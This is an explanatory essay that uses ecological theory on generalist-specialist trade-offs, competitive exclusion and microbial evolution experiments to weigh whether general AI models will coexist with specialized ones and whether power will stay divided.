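# Generalist–specialist trade-offs and whether general AI models can share a market with specialized ones

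## What is the argument from trade-offs to coexisting AI systems?

In ecology, a generalist is a type of organism that uses many resources, and a specialist is a type that uses few. Biologists have long asked why the two coexist, since a type that can live on almost anything would seem to have the advantage. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, trace the question to the ecologist Richard Levins, who asked why all species aren't flexible generalists, given that all natural environments vary. The usual answer is that being able to use many resources makes an organism worse at using each one.

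The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. Companies sell AI models that write, program, translate and answer questions about medicine or law. If one model could do every task better than its rivals, and as cheaply, it is not obvious why anyone would pay for another. Several people who work on AI still expect many different systems to persist, for reasons similar to those ecologists give for the variety of species.

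### How ecologists explain coexistence

In ecology, competition begins with a limiting resource, one whose shortage holds down a population's growth, such as food for flour beetles in a closed container. The biologist Thomas Park and his collaborators spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers under various conditions, and one species died out in every experiment. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, cited these results as cases of competitive exclusion, in which the same resource limits several competitors in the same way and all but one die out. The principle predicts that only one species will survive but not which one, and in Park's experiments the same species did not always win, even under conditions he tried to hold constant.

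A very small advantage is enough for one competitor to displace another. Hardin imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, drawing on each account in proportion to its size. These withdrawals don't change the ratio between the accounts, but interest multiplies it by 1.0201/1.02 every year, so the depositor earning 2.01 percent eventually holds practically everything. Starting from equal deposits, that account would take about 47,000 years to become a hundred times as large as the other.

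Competitors can avoid this outcome if they occupy different niches. A niche is the set of resources and conditions on which a type lives, such as seeds of a certain size on a certain island. The ornithologist David Lack studied three species of ground finch that share the same habitat on the same Galápagos islands. The larger species tend to eat larger seeds, but Lack at first agreed with earlier naturalists that the birds' different beaks were not adaptations to different food. He later changed his mind, reasoning that species with identical needs could not have lasted together and that something must keep them from competing fully. Ecologists use the term niche partitioning when competitors coexist because a different resource or condition mainly limits each one. Lack started from the theory and used it to interpret the birds' differences. Hardin defended this approach but granted that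 it can become circular, since an ecologist who finds two similar species coexisting can always keep looking for a hidden difference.

Competition sometimes causes species that live together to evolve greater differences in the traits they use to get resources. This is called character displacement. For example, two finch species might evolve beaks that differ more on an island they share than on islands where each lives alone.

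If breadth has a drawback, it is usually described as a trade-off, meaning that with total resources held fixed, a type that gets better at one thing gets worse at another. Bono, Draghi and Turner (2020), in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, compare a generalist to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but may do any one of them worse than a dedicated tool such as a can opener. Their main biological example is a virus that typically infects one kind of bacterium. Mutants that can also infect other species are generalists by comparison, and experiments can test whether they grow worse on the original host. Without a trade-off, a best-at-everything type is possible, meaning one that is at least as good as every rival on every resource, cost included, and better on some.

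Levins inferred from the continuing presence of specialists that breadth has a disadvantage. Applying the idea to AI requires reasoning in the other direction, from the disadvantage of breadth to the survival of specialists, because their survival is in dispute.

### General models and specialized systems

A general model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI model trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task. It has parameters, often many billions, which are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set most of their values in pretraining, when they run the model over an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the parameters until it predicts that material well. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal documents, to fit the model to a purpose. Refinement after the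 main training is a growing source of improvement, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 of these in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Scaling means increasing compute, data and parameters to get a more capable model. *The Case for Artificial Manifold Intelligence*, an essay that favours putting more effort into small specialized models, describes the prevailing belief that scaling leads to a single system that can do everything. Developers have also begun to use more compute when running models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits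 significant gains, particularly in mathematics, coding and science, to systems that generate intermediate steps before they answer.

A specialized system is an AI system whose developers have tailored its architecture, training data or tuning to a narrow set of tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give the example of chess programs, which play far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever. Developers can build a specialized system from scratch or by fine-tuning a general model.

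### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Competitors coexist by dividing niches only if none of them is best at everything.
2. AI models compete for tasks, users and compute much as organisms compete for resources.
3. General models face lasting trade-offs against specialized ones.
4. So several kinds of AI system will coexist.
5. So power will stay divided.

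Premise 1 comes from ecology, where theorists derive it from equations for population growth. Hardin found an early version in the work of A. J. Nicholson, who wrote in 1933 that each species in a lasting mixture must have an advantage over all the others in at least one of the factors that control its numbers. Ecologists still disagree about how much of nature this reasoning explains. Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022), in *Moving beyond the “Diversity Paradox”*, accept that species with identical requirements cannot coexist, but object to treating exclusion as the normal outcome and every diverse community as a deviation from it.

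The move from organisms to products in premise 2 has a long history. Hardin applied exclusion to firms and thought that unrestricted competition ends in monopoly. He described a company that puts out a slightly different product as practising "ecological differentiation". Simha and colleagues note that economists have borrowed population models and ecologists have borrowed from microeconomics. For AI, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that users will neglect models that are too costly, unreliable or inaccurate in the domains that matter, and will turn to systems that fit those domains better.

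Goldfeder and colleagues also defend premise 3, with two arguments. The first is David Wolpert and William Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm or optimization strategy works best for every problem. The second is that if a developer divides a fixed amount of energy E equally among n tasks, each task receives E/n, which approaches zero as n grows without limit. A system that concentrates the same energy on a few tasks should therefore do better on those. Both arguments are strongest when the range of tasks is unlimited. Buyers of AI want a finite number of tasks done, many of them related, so the size of the trade-off in practice is still an empirical question.

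Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish step 4, because premise 1 gives only a necessary condition for coexistence. Several kinds of model might fail to establish themselves even if no model is best at everything. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a possible mechanism for coexistence on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the gains from very capable AI would not all go to whichever company got there first. Sutskever answered that rivals would enter and that competition would push them to specialize in different niches, as he said it does in markets and in evolution. One company might become much better at some complicated area of economic activity and another at litigation.

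Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, made a similar forecast in March 2026 in No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*. He compared AI models to animal brains, which vary greatly because animals fill different niches, and expected "more speciation" among models. Smaller models could keep a competent core and run faster on the tasks their users care about. His example was a group of releases for mathematicians who work in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He said he had not yet seen much speciation. His impression was that each leading laboratory was trying to build one model that is good at everything, partly because laboratories cannot know in advance what a user will ask.

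Step 5 concerns the distribution of power, whereas the earlier steps concern kinds of AI system. In a multipolar world, several independent AI systems or their owners hold power. The opposite is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine with abilities far beyond those of humans. Bostrom adds that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. Many kinds of AI system could therefore coexist under one, so step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone.

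### The opposing argument

Opponents can accept premises 1 and 2 but deny premise 3. They argue that scaling removes the trade-offs because, with enough compute, data and parameters, a general model becomes at least as good as any specialized system on every task, at no greater cost. One type would then be best at everything, and premise 1 would count against coexistence because the general model's rivals would have no niche in which they hold an advantage.

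Greater resources alone would not bring this about, since the owner of a specialized system can buy more compute too. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that specialized systems can improve as AI in general improves. Opponents need a reason why breadth would stop being a disadvantage. One possible reason is that skills might carry over, so that training on one task also helps with others. Sarah Guo, who interviewed Karpathy on No Priors, said that some research groups expect a model that gets better at writing code to get better at everything. Karpathy thought that at most a little of this was happening. Another possible reason is that many tasks have a ceiling beyond which more skill has no value to the buyer, so a specialist cannot pull ahead.

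Patel put a different version of the objection to Sutskever. Suppose one company is first to build an AI that learns as well as a person does. It could set a separate copy to learn every job in the economy, and learning accounting would not make one copy's counterpart any worse at surgery. Sutskever called the argument valid but said he still had a strong intuition that events would go another way. He suggested that a company that has put a great deal of compute and experience into becoming excellent at one thing holds a position that others will not want to pay to reproduce. In this reply, the trade-off comes from the company's budget rather than the model, because the AI could learn anything but its owner has to choose what to spend on.

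The argument therefore depends largely on whether resources are really fixed. The same disagreement arose when Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that human intelligence is specialized. Hassabis and Musk hold that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

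Doubts about scaling also do not establish that general and specialized systems will coexist. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. General models could reach such a plateau and still be ahead of every specialized system.

### Where the comparison with ecology is loose

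Unlike species, which cannot choose their traits, AI developers design their models and study those of their competitors. Sutskever recalled that when one company made an advance, another would scramble to produce something similar, and the two would then compete on price. He also thought that pretrained models resemble one another because companies train them on the same data, and that differences begin to appear in later stages of training. Imitation can also happen within a company. Karpathy described a pressure to make a good coding model and then merge it back into the main one, which would give the generalist a skill that might have supported a separate specialist.

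Copying also speeds up competition. An organism with an advantage spreads over generations, but a developer can run as many copies of a new model as its chips allow, so nothing in AI corresponds closely to the slow compounding in Hardin's bank example. People can also interfere with competition in ways that no species can, and Hardin's list of these includes cartels, patents and laws against monopoly.

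The comparison is perhaps weakest on ownership. One firm can own a general model and a dozen specialized ones, keep a model that loses money because it helps to sell another, or retire a model that customers still want. Premises 2 and 3 concern competition between models, while step 5 concerns the people or systems that control them. A single company could own all the models in a market, even if there were many kinds.

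## Why can competitors share a habitat only if none is best at everything?

Premise 1, that no coexisting competitor can be best at everything, follows from a simple model in which each type grows on the food its rivals leave. Less obviously, a generalist in this model can displace specialists even though each of them uses one resource better than the generalist does.

### A model with two resources

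Suppose that several types of bird live on seeds and insects, and that a bird can make up for a shortage of one food by eating more of the other. Let R₁ be the amount of seeds left uneaten and R₂ the amount of insects. Each type's population then grows, per bird, at the rate

a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ − m

Here a₁ and a₂ measure how good the type is at finding and using seeds and insects, and m is its upkeep, the intake at which births just replace deaths. A growing population eats more, so R₁ and R₂ fall until the rate reaches zero and the population stops growing. *Evolution of resource specialisation in competitive metacommunities* (Wickman, Diehl and Brännström, 2019) uses a more realistic version in which consumers need time to handle their food, so intake levels off when food is plentiful. If handling time and upkeep are the same for every type, each type still stops growing at a fixed value of a₁R₁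 + a₂R₂, and the same types win.

Now suppose type B uses both foods at least as well as type A, needs no more food to maintain itself, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. If A has the habitat to itself, it eats the food down to the level at which its births just replace its deaths. If a few Bs then arrive, their advantage lets them multiply on food that is only enough to keep A's numbers steady. As they eat the food down further, A can no longer replace its dead and dies out.

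Changes in the food supply don't save A. At any moment, B's growth rate minus A's is

(b₁ − a₁)R₁ + (b₂ − a₂)R₂ + (A's upkeep − B's upkeep)

where b₁ and b₂ are B's abilities. None of the three terms can be negative, and at least one is positive while both foods are present. B therefore gains on A in good seasons and bad ones, as the account with the higher interest rate did in Hardin's bank.

### How a mediocre generalist can win

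Suppose next that seeds and insects arrive at equal rates and that every type has an upkeep of 1. The seed specialist has abilities (1, 0), meaning a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, and the insect specialist has (0, 1). The generalist has (g, g), where g is between 0 and 1, so each specialist beats it at one food and none of the three types is best at everything.

When only the specialists are present, they eat seeds down to R₁ = 1 and insects down to R₂ = 1. A few generalists arriving then grow at g + g − 1, or 2g − 1, which is positive only if g is above 1/2. When only generalists are present, they break even at gR₁ + gR₂ = 1. Equal supply makes the two foods equally scarce, so R₁ and R₂ both settle at 1/(2g). A few specialists arriving then grow at 1/(2g) − 1, which is positive only if g is below 1/2.

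| Generalist's ability g | Growth of a few generalists among specialists | Growth of a few specialists among generalists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.25 | Both specialists stay and the generalist dies out |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | All three types break even together |
| 0.6 | +0.20 | −0.17 | The generalist displaces both specialists |

At g = 0.6, the generalist is only 60% as good as each specialist at that specialist's own food. It still wins because it gets 0.6 from seeds and 0.6 from insects, for a total of 1.2, while a specialist gets 1 from its single food. This kind of coexistence therefore requires that no type be best at everything, but that condition is not enough to guarantee it.

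If one food is supplied in greater quantity, its specialist can sometimes live alongside a generalist. Suppose that seeds make up 70 percent of the supply and that uneaten food of both kinds decays at the same rate. A generalist with g = 0.6 still breaks even when R₁ + R₂ = 1/0.6, or about 1.67, leaving 1.17 of seeds and 0.50 of insects. Seed specialists need only 1, so they move in and eat the seeds down to that level. The generalist survives alongside them with insects at 0.67, which is too low for the insect specialist. Under these assumptions, a specialist can join the generalist whenever its food makes up a larger share of the supply than g. If g reaches 1, no share is large enough, because the generalist matches each specialist at its own food and beats it at the other.

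The model also limits how many types can coexist. On a graph of R₁ against R₂, each type breaks even along a straight line. Two lines can cross at a point where both types hold steady, but three lines meet at one point only by coincidence. In *Species diversity rises exponentially with the number of available resources*, Laan and de Polavieja (2018) credit the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Levins with the general result that the number of coexisting species will not usually exceed the number of limiting resources.

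Laan and de Polavieja built a model that is an exception to this rule. Each species fights or yields in a separate contest over each of N resources. The benefit of fighting falls as more competitors fight, and up to 2^N species can coexist, or 256 on eight resources. But when they made small random changes to the payoffs, diversity slowly collapsed. Adding a small effect by which each species limited its own growth, such as a disease that spreads only within that species, stopped the collapse.

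Coexistence may also fail when competitors need resources that can't replace each other. A plant can't make up for missing phosphorus with extra nitrogen. Wickman and colleagues explain that two competitors coexist stably only if each consumes relatively more of the resource that more strongly limits its own growth. A plant that is good at taking up nitrogen tends to run short of phosphorus, but it consumes mostly nitrogen, so it harms a rival that is short of nitrogen more than it harms itself. In their model this makes coexistence unstable, though the result depends on the assumption that consumers take more of whichever resource is more available to them.

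### The shape of the trade-off

Levins studied these questions with a diagram called a fitness set. Each point represents a possible type of organism, with its performance in one environment on the horizontal axis and in another on the vertical axis. The outer edge, with specialists at its ends, is the Pareto front, the set of types that cannot improve in one environment without getting worse in the other.

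In the bird example, the threshold is 1/2 because a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5). If the edge of the fitness set curves outward from that line, the generalist in the middle is more than half as good as each specialist and does better overall. If the edge curves inward, specialists do better. Models of parasites that can infect two kinds of host have the same threshold. Visher and Boots report that in these models, specialists evolve when a generalist is less than half as fit on each host as that host's specialist.

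Levins also showed that the outcome depends on how an organism encounters its environments. In a fine-grained environment, an individual meets all the conditions within its lifetime, so its success depends on its average performance. In a coarse-grained environment, an individual meets only one condition, but its offspring may meet another. According to Visher and Boots, when an inward-sagging edge penalises breadth and conditions vary over time, fine grain favours a single specialist and coarse grain favours several.

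Coarse grain can favour a mixture of specialists, for example when wet and dry years alternate and there is one generation a year. If each specialist multiplies by 1 in its good year and by 0.1 in its bad one, a population with only one type of specialist shrinks to 0.1 of its size over two years. A generalist population that multiplies by 0.4 every year shrinks to 0.16. A population that produces both specialists in equal numbers every generation multiplies by 0.55 every year, the average of 1 and 0.1, and shrinks to about 0.30.

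Later models of changing environments differ on whether specialists or generalists win. *How the storage effect and the number of temporal niches affect biodiversity* models seasonal environments in which specialists on one season outcompete generalists if all individuals compete in a common pool. *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity* reports the opposite for species that differ in how they respond to fluctuating resources. A specialist on large fluctuations can coexist with a specialist on small ones, but there is usually a generalist that can invade and exclude them both.

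A trade-off that strongly favours specialists may produce only a few kinds of them. Wickman and colleagues simulated evolution in nine landscapes where the supply of two resources varied from place to place. When the resources could replace each other and the trade-off strongly favoured specialists, two specialists evolved, one for each resource, and together they took both resources everywhere. Milder trade-offs allowed types suited to local mixtures of the resources to evolve, and one landscape with a milder trade-off ended up with seven types.

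### Chesson's condition

The ecologist Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, expresses the requirements for coexistence with two quantities. The average fitness of a species, κ, is its intake when resources are at their most abundant, minus its upkeep, divided by the sensitivity of its growth to changes in resources. It measures how well the species as a whole does in the habitat. The niche overlap, ρ, measures how far two species use the same resources, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Two species coexist stably if

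ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

With an overlap of 2/3, for example, one species can be up to 1.5 times as fit as the other without excluding it. Any advantage leads to exclusion when the overlap is complete. A fitness advantage matters less when overlap is low, because a fitter species harms its rival only to the extent that they use the same resources.

In Chesson's model, the birds' foods are living populations that regrow, but the threshold for the generalist is still 1/2 when the foods are equally productive. The generalist and the seed specialist have an overlap of 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of g, so for the two to coexist, the generalist's fitness divided by the specialist's must lie between 0.71 and 1.41. If each food has an abundance of 5 before any bird eats it, the ratio is 1.33 at g = 0.4, which allows coexistence. The ratio is too high at g = 0.6, where it is 1.47, and at g = 1,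 where the generalist is best at everything and the ratio is 1.59.

A type that is best at everything always violates the coexistence condition. *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) shows that two species satisfy this condition exactly when each can increase from very small numbers while the other is at its steady level. An inferior type can't do this, because its rival has already eaten the food down to a level at which the inferior type declines. The fitness ratio must then be at or beyond the limit set by the overlap. Low overlap doesn't help the inferior type, because a rival that is at least as good on every resource also uses whichever resource the inferior type depends on.

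The condition applies to pairs, and larger communities can behave differently. At g = 0.4, the generalist can coexist with just the seed specialist, getting most of its food from insects. Once the insect specialist arrives, the generalist dies out, as the table above shows. Song and colleagues warn that even if every species in a larger community can increase when rare, they won't necessarily all coexist, because one species' successful invasion may drive others extinct.

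Conversely, a species that can persist in a community may be unable to return once it is removed. Laan and de Polavieja removed a species from a simulated community in which it had been able to persist, let the others settle, and then put a few individuals back. The species declined in all 600 runs.

### Superspecies and the universal trade-off hypothesis

The ecologist David Tilman calls a hypothetical species that is best at everything a "superspecies", and Jamie Kneitel and Jonathan Chase named it a "Hutchinsonian demon". "Everything" includes much more than feeding. In the bird example, a generalist with g = 0.6 and an upkeep of 1 leaves 0.83 of each food when supply is equal. A seed specialist with the same upkeep starves on that, but lowering its upkeep to 0.8 is enough to let it survive.

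Differences in defence against predators can also help competitors coexist. Chesson notes that when a predator mainly attacks the dominant competitor, that competitor needs more resources to replace its dead. This lowers its average fitness and may let weaker competitors remain. A species that loses every contest for a patch of ground can persist if it disperses to empty patches first.

Adler, Fajardo and colleagues (2013), in *Trait-based tests of coexistence mechanisms*, simulated a trade-off of this wider kind among plants. Species with large seeds could tolerate poor ground but produced fewer seeds. Each cell in the simulated landscape held one plant, and cells opened up as plants died at random. When all cells were equally rich, only one species survived. More species survived as the cells became more varied, with large-seeded plants on the poorest ground. The trade-off was present in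 both cases, so it preserved diversity only where conditions varied across the habitat.

A trade-off among living species doesn't prove that a species that is best at everything is impossible. Oikos' *Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?* (2011), a blog post that adapts an argument by the economist Nick Rowe, compares possible organisms to the holes a shotgun makes in a target. Each hole's position gives an organism's score on two useful traits, and nothing prevents a high score on both. Competition removes every organism that another beats on both traits. Unless one organism happens to be best at both, the survivors lie along the upper right edge of the holes, where a higher score on one trait goes with a lower score on the other. Competition alone can therefore produce what looks like a constraint. The post adds that measured trade-offs between environments are weaker and less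 common than biologists tend to expect.

Fossil evidence suggests that a deeper constraint underlies this pattern. Tilman (2011), in *Diversification, Biotic Interchange, and the Universal Trade-Off Hypothesis*, considered what happened when long-isolated regions came into contact and their species mixed. Among molluscs, mammals, trees and other groups, ecologically similar species coexisted for a million years or more after they met, with rare exceptions. If evolution could improve organisms without compensating costs, one region's species should sometimes have become better at everything and displaced the other's.

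Tilman's universal trade-off hypothesis is that the same trade-offs bound species in both regions throughout millions of years of separate evolution. From how long the species persisted together, he estimated that the two regions' trade-offs differed by less than 0.1 percent when the species met. This reverses the reasoning of Hardin's bank example, inferring a very small advantage from a long period without exclusion. The inference depends on how much the species overlapped in the resources they used. Under Chesson's condition, species that use different resources can coexist indefinitely despite a large difference in fitness, so their survival is weak evidence about whether one region's species were better. Tilman presented the hypothesis as a possibility for further work to test.

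### Coexistence through neutral drift

Neutral theory, which the ecologist Stephen Hubbell developed, explains diversity without trade-offs. It treats competing species as ecologically identical, so an individual's neighbours affect it the same way whatever their species. In Chesson's terms, all species have equal fitness and their niches overlap completely. Nothing helps a rare species recover, so chance births and deaths eventually eliminate one species after another. New species and immigrants replace those lost.

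This process can be very slow. In a population of a million split equally between two types, chance takes on the order of a million generations to eliminate one. The same thing happens in the bird model when g is exactly 0.5, where a range of mixtures of generalists and specialists can hold steady until chance shifts the numbers.

In neutral theory, species last because none is better than another. The theory is a reason to doubt that every diverse community has divided up its niches, but it doesn't explain how a type could last alongside a superior rival. In a population of a million, even an advantage of one part in ten thousand outweighs chance once both types are common.

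Neutral theory's main success is predicting how many species in a community are common and how many are rare. Other models do this about as well. Laan and de Polavieja compared four models on two datasets, and neutral theory best fitted the trees of a Panamanian forest, while their own model best fitted Mediterranean plankton. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the species are equal. Chesson adds that neutral theory has often failed on other predictions and can't predict which species will gain or lose when the environment changes.

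### Forests without the expected trade-offs

Evidence from forests is a more direct objection. Trees compete for a few resources, such as light, water and nutrients, and in models with so few resources, many species can coexist only if precise trade-offs separate them. *High-dimensional coexistence based on individual variation* (Clark, Bell and colleagues, 2010) examined about 26,000 trees of dozens of species for those trade-offs, in 11 plots in the southeastern United States, some of which researchers had followed for up to 18 years. It compared growth, seed production and survival, and included experiments that opened gaps in the canopy. The species overlapped broadly in all these rates, and the trade-offs ecologists usually use to explain forest diversity were absent.

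Clark and colleagues did find differences when they compared individual trees from year to year. Trees of the same species tended to have good and bad years together, much more than trees of different species did. They concluded that many factors, most of them unmeasured, limit trees, and that each tree competes most strongly with others of its own species. *A universal coexistence hypothesis resolves the biodiversity paradox* goes further, arguing that species differ in so many ways that high diversity is almost inevitable. It also notes that new species repeatedly invade diverse forests without having specialized trade-offs.

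Others think the problem is that the models are too simple. *Multitrait successional forest dynamics enable diverse competitive coexistence* (2017) argues that earlier models of forest regrowth allowed few species to coexist because they left out features common to all vegetation. The Journal of Ecology Blog's *Tropical Forest Species Coexistence and Surprisingly Simple Models* (2025) suggests that patchy light, water and soil, and differences in size and growth among trees of the same species, could explain much of the diversity in tropical forests.

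The forest data give ecologists less reason to expect that comparing two or three traits will reveal each species' compensating advantage. But none of this work shows trees coexisting with a species that is best at everything. A tree that grew more slowly, seeded less and died sooner than a rival in every place and every year would still lose to that rival.

A superspecies also becomes less likely when many factors matter. Suppose two species each have an even chance of leading on any one factor. With ten independent factors, the chance that one of them leads on all ten is 1 in 512. The chance is higher if a species that does well on one factor tends to do well on the rest.

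## Do generalist organisms pay for their breadth?

In the two-resource model, a generalist with g below 1 does worse than each specialist on that specialist's own food. Biologists call this the jack-of-all-trades principle. The principle is that in every environment a generalist uses, a specialist on that environment has higher fitness. Fitness is a type's success at reproducing, which researchers studying microbes often measure as a population's growth rate.

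A specialist's poor performance outside its usual environment is not evidence that generalists perform worse because of their breadth. A bacterium can lose the ability to digest lactose and still grow no better on glucose than one that digests both.

Antagonistic pleiotropy is the usual explanation for why generalists would be less fit than specialists in the specialists' own environments. It occurs when a mutation raises fitness in one environment and lowers it in another. If most useful mutations did this, no lineage could become highly fit in one environment without becoming less fit in others. Researchers can look for it directly by measuring how single mutations affect fitness in different environments.

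### Single mutations in *E. coli*

Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, studied mutations that natural selection had barely filtered. They grew 38 lines of *E. coli* on a rich medium and restarted each line every day from one randomly chosen colony, so chance decided which non-lethal mutations survived. They sequenced the bacteria at intervals and found 80 mutants that each differed from an immediate ancestor by a single mutation. They compared each mutant's growth with its ancestor's on 11 carbon sources, including glucose, lactose and malate, and counted any difference under 5 percent as no effect.

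Eleven carbon sources make 55 pairs, so 80 mutations gave 4,400 comparisons. In about 46 percent of them, the mutation changed growth on both resources. The two effects went in the same direction in about 35 percent of all comparisons and in opposite directions in about 11 percent. If a mutation's effects on the two resources were unrelated, about 16 percent would have gone in opposite directions. Although 72 of the 80 mutations had opposite effects (antagonistic pleiotropy) on at least one pair of resources, the typical mutation did so for only six of the 55 pairs, and a large gain on one resource often came with a small loss on the other.

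Sane and colleagues also report that only about 4 percent of beneficial mutations showed opposite effects, against 40 percent expected by chance. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 11 percent. An opposite effect always includes a benefit on one of the two resources, so all of the roughly 480 opposite effects count among beneficial mutations. For 480 to be 4 percent of the total, there would have to be about 12,000 comparisons, but the experiment provides at most 8,800, even if each pair counts once in each direction. The 4 percent may be a share of all mutations instead. If opposite effects fell short of chance by the same proportion among beneficial mutations as they did overall, the share would be about 27 percent. Earlier studies cited by Sane and colleagues found antagonistic pleiotropy in 10 to 14 percent of about 20 beneficial mutations. On any of these figures, most beneficial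 mutations had no measured harmful effect on another resource.

The experiment could have missed some trade-offs. The 11 environments differed only in the food supplied, and Sane and colleagues note that opposite effects may be more common between very different traits, such as feeding and surviving stress. The 5 percent cutoff also means that a loss of 1 percent would count as no effect, though it is far larger than the gap between the interest rates in Hardin's bank example.

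### Fifty thousand generations on glucose

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started a long-term experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food they could use. Every day researchers move 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, which allows between six and seven generations of growth. If adapting to glucose makes bacteria worse at using other foods, these populations should have lost some of their ability to use those foods.

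Vaughn Cooper and Lenski measured how the bacteria's respiration on 95 carbon sources changed over the first 20,000 generations and found that it had declined on many of them. They considered two causes, antagonistic pleiotropy and mutation accumulation. In mutation accumulation, mutations that damage an unused function spread by chance because selection no longer removes them. Several findings suggested antagonistic pleiotropy. The losses came early, when adaptation to glucose was fastest, and separate populations lost many of the same abilities. Some populations had also developed defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold. Mutation accumulation should have damaged these populations much more than the others, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

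Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and found that respiration had also declined on glucose, even though the bacteria's competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70 percent in the first 20,000 generations. Because of this mismatch, they measured growth directly, at 20,000 and 50,000 generations. In the table, each strain on each food counts as one comparison with the ancestor.

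| Strains | Faster growth than the ancestor | Slower growth than the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate, 20,000 generations | 118 | 58 |
| Mutators, 20,000 generations | 47 | 41 |
| Normal mutation rate, 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |

At 20,000 generations the bacteria had improved on other foods more often than they had declined, even though Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the respiration test showed losses. By 50,000 generations losses outnumbered gains overall, but only because of the mutators. The mutators' losses looked like accumulated damage. Random mutations tend to make proteins unstable, and unstable proteins work better at lower temperatures. Compared with the ancestor, the mutators at 50,000 generations did better at 30°C than at 37°C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases, while the other strains did not show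 this pattern.

Leiby and Marx also tested whether the bacteria had declined most on foods that they process very differently from glucose. The reasoning, explained in *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast*, is that the more similar two tasks are, the less likely they are to interfere with each other. Leiby and Marx estimated similarity with a model of the bacterium's metabolism, but the estimates did not predict which foods the bacteria got worse at using.

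Cooper accepted much of this in a commentary, *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014), but still attributed the early losses to antagonistic pleiotropy. He calculated that, at the ancestor's mutation rate, only a handful of harmless mutations would have spread through a population by the time those losses appeared, too few to explain why separate populations lost the same abilities. Leiby and Marx also accept that some trade-offs occurred, and mention that every population lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on. The two sides disagree mainly about how many of the early losses were real.

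Under either explanation, the populations were becoming specialists, but only antagonistic pleiotropy gives a reason to expect a generalist to grow more slowly on glucose. If unused functions simply decay, a bacterium that kept them all working could grow on glucose just as fast.

### Experiments that found a cost

Viruses provide clearer evidence that breadth can directly reduce fitness. Bono and colleagues use the virus φ6 as their main example. In *Frequency and Fitness Consequences of Bacteriophage Φ6 Host Range Mutations* (2014), Ford, Sun and colleagues isolated 69 φ6 mutants that could infect a second kind of bacterium as well as their usual host. Of the 13 genetically distinct mutants they tested on the usual host, 12 grew worse than the unmutated virus. An earlier study of φ6 found a loss of fitness in seven of nine cases.

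The cause appears to be a protein on the virus's surface that attaches to the host. The mutations that broaden the virus's range change this protein, which then has to fit two kinds of cell instead of one. A bacterium can use separate enzymes for separate sugars, which may be one reason Sane and colleagues found less conflict between adapting to different foods.

Even in φ6, how much a broader host range reduces growth on the original host depends on the mutation. Bono and colleagues describe some mutations that broadened the range and left growth on the original host unchanged or improved. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* reports that, among mutants that had gained a different host, those that grew well on the new host also tended to grow well on the old one. Ford and colleagues also tested the mutants soon after they gained the new host, before further mutations could compensate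 for any harm.

In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared generalists with specialists in the conditions the specialists had adapted to. They grew 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations, some with a constant level of salt or copper and others with a level that changed every day. Yeast that adapted to constant high salt usually became worse at living without it, but yeast that adapted to copper rarely showed a comparable decline.

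In this experiment, most lineages under changing conditions lost some performance in exchange for breadth, as the jack-of-all-trades principle predicts. But a few improved both with and without the chemical, and some of these became fitter than the specialists in the specialists' own constant environment.

### Comparisons across species

Comparing living species shows the results of much longer evolution than experiments on microbes, which follow a few lineages for a limited time. GLBRC's *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth in yeasts* analyzed 1,154 strains from nearly all known species in one ancient group of yeasts and found no evidence of trade-offs that would explain why some can use many more carbon sources than others. The differences came from genes for particular metabolic pathways.

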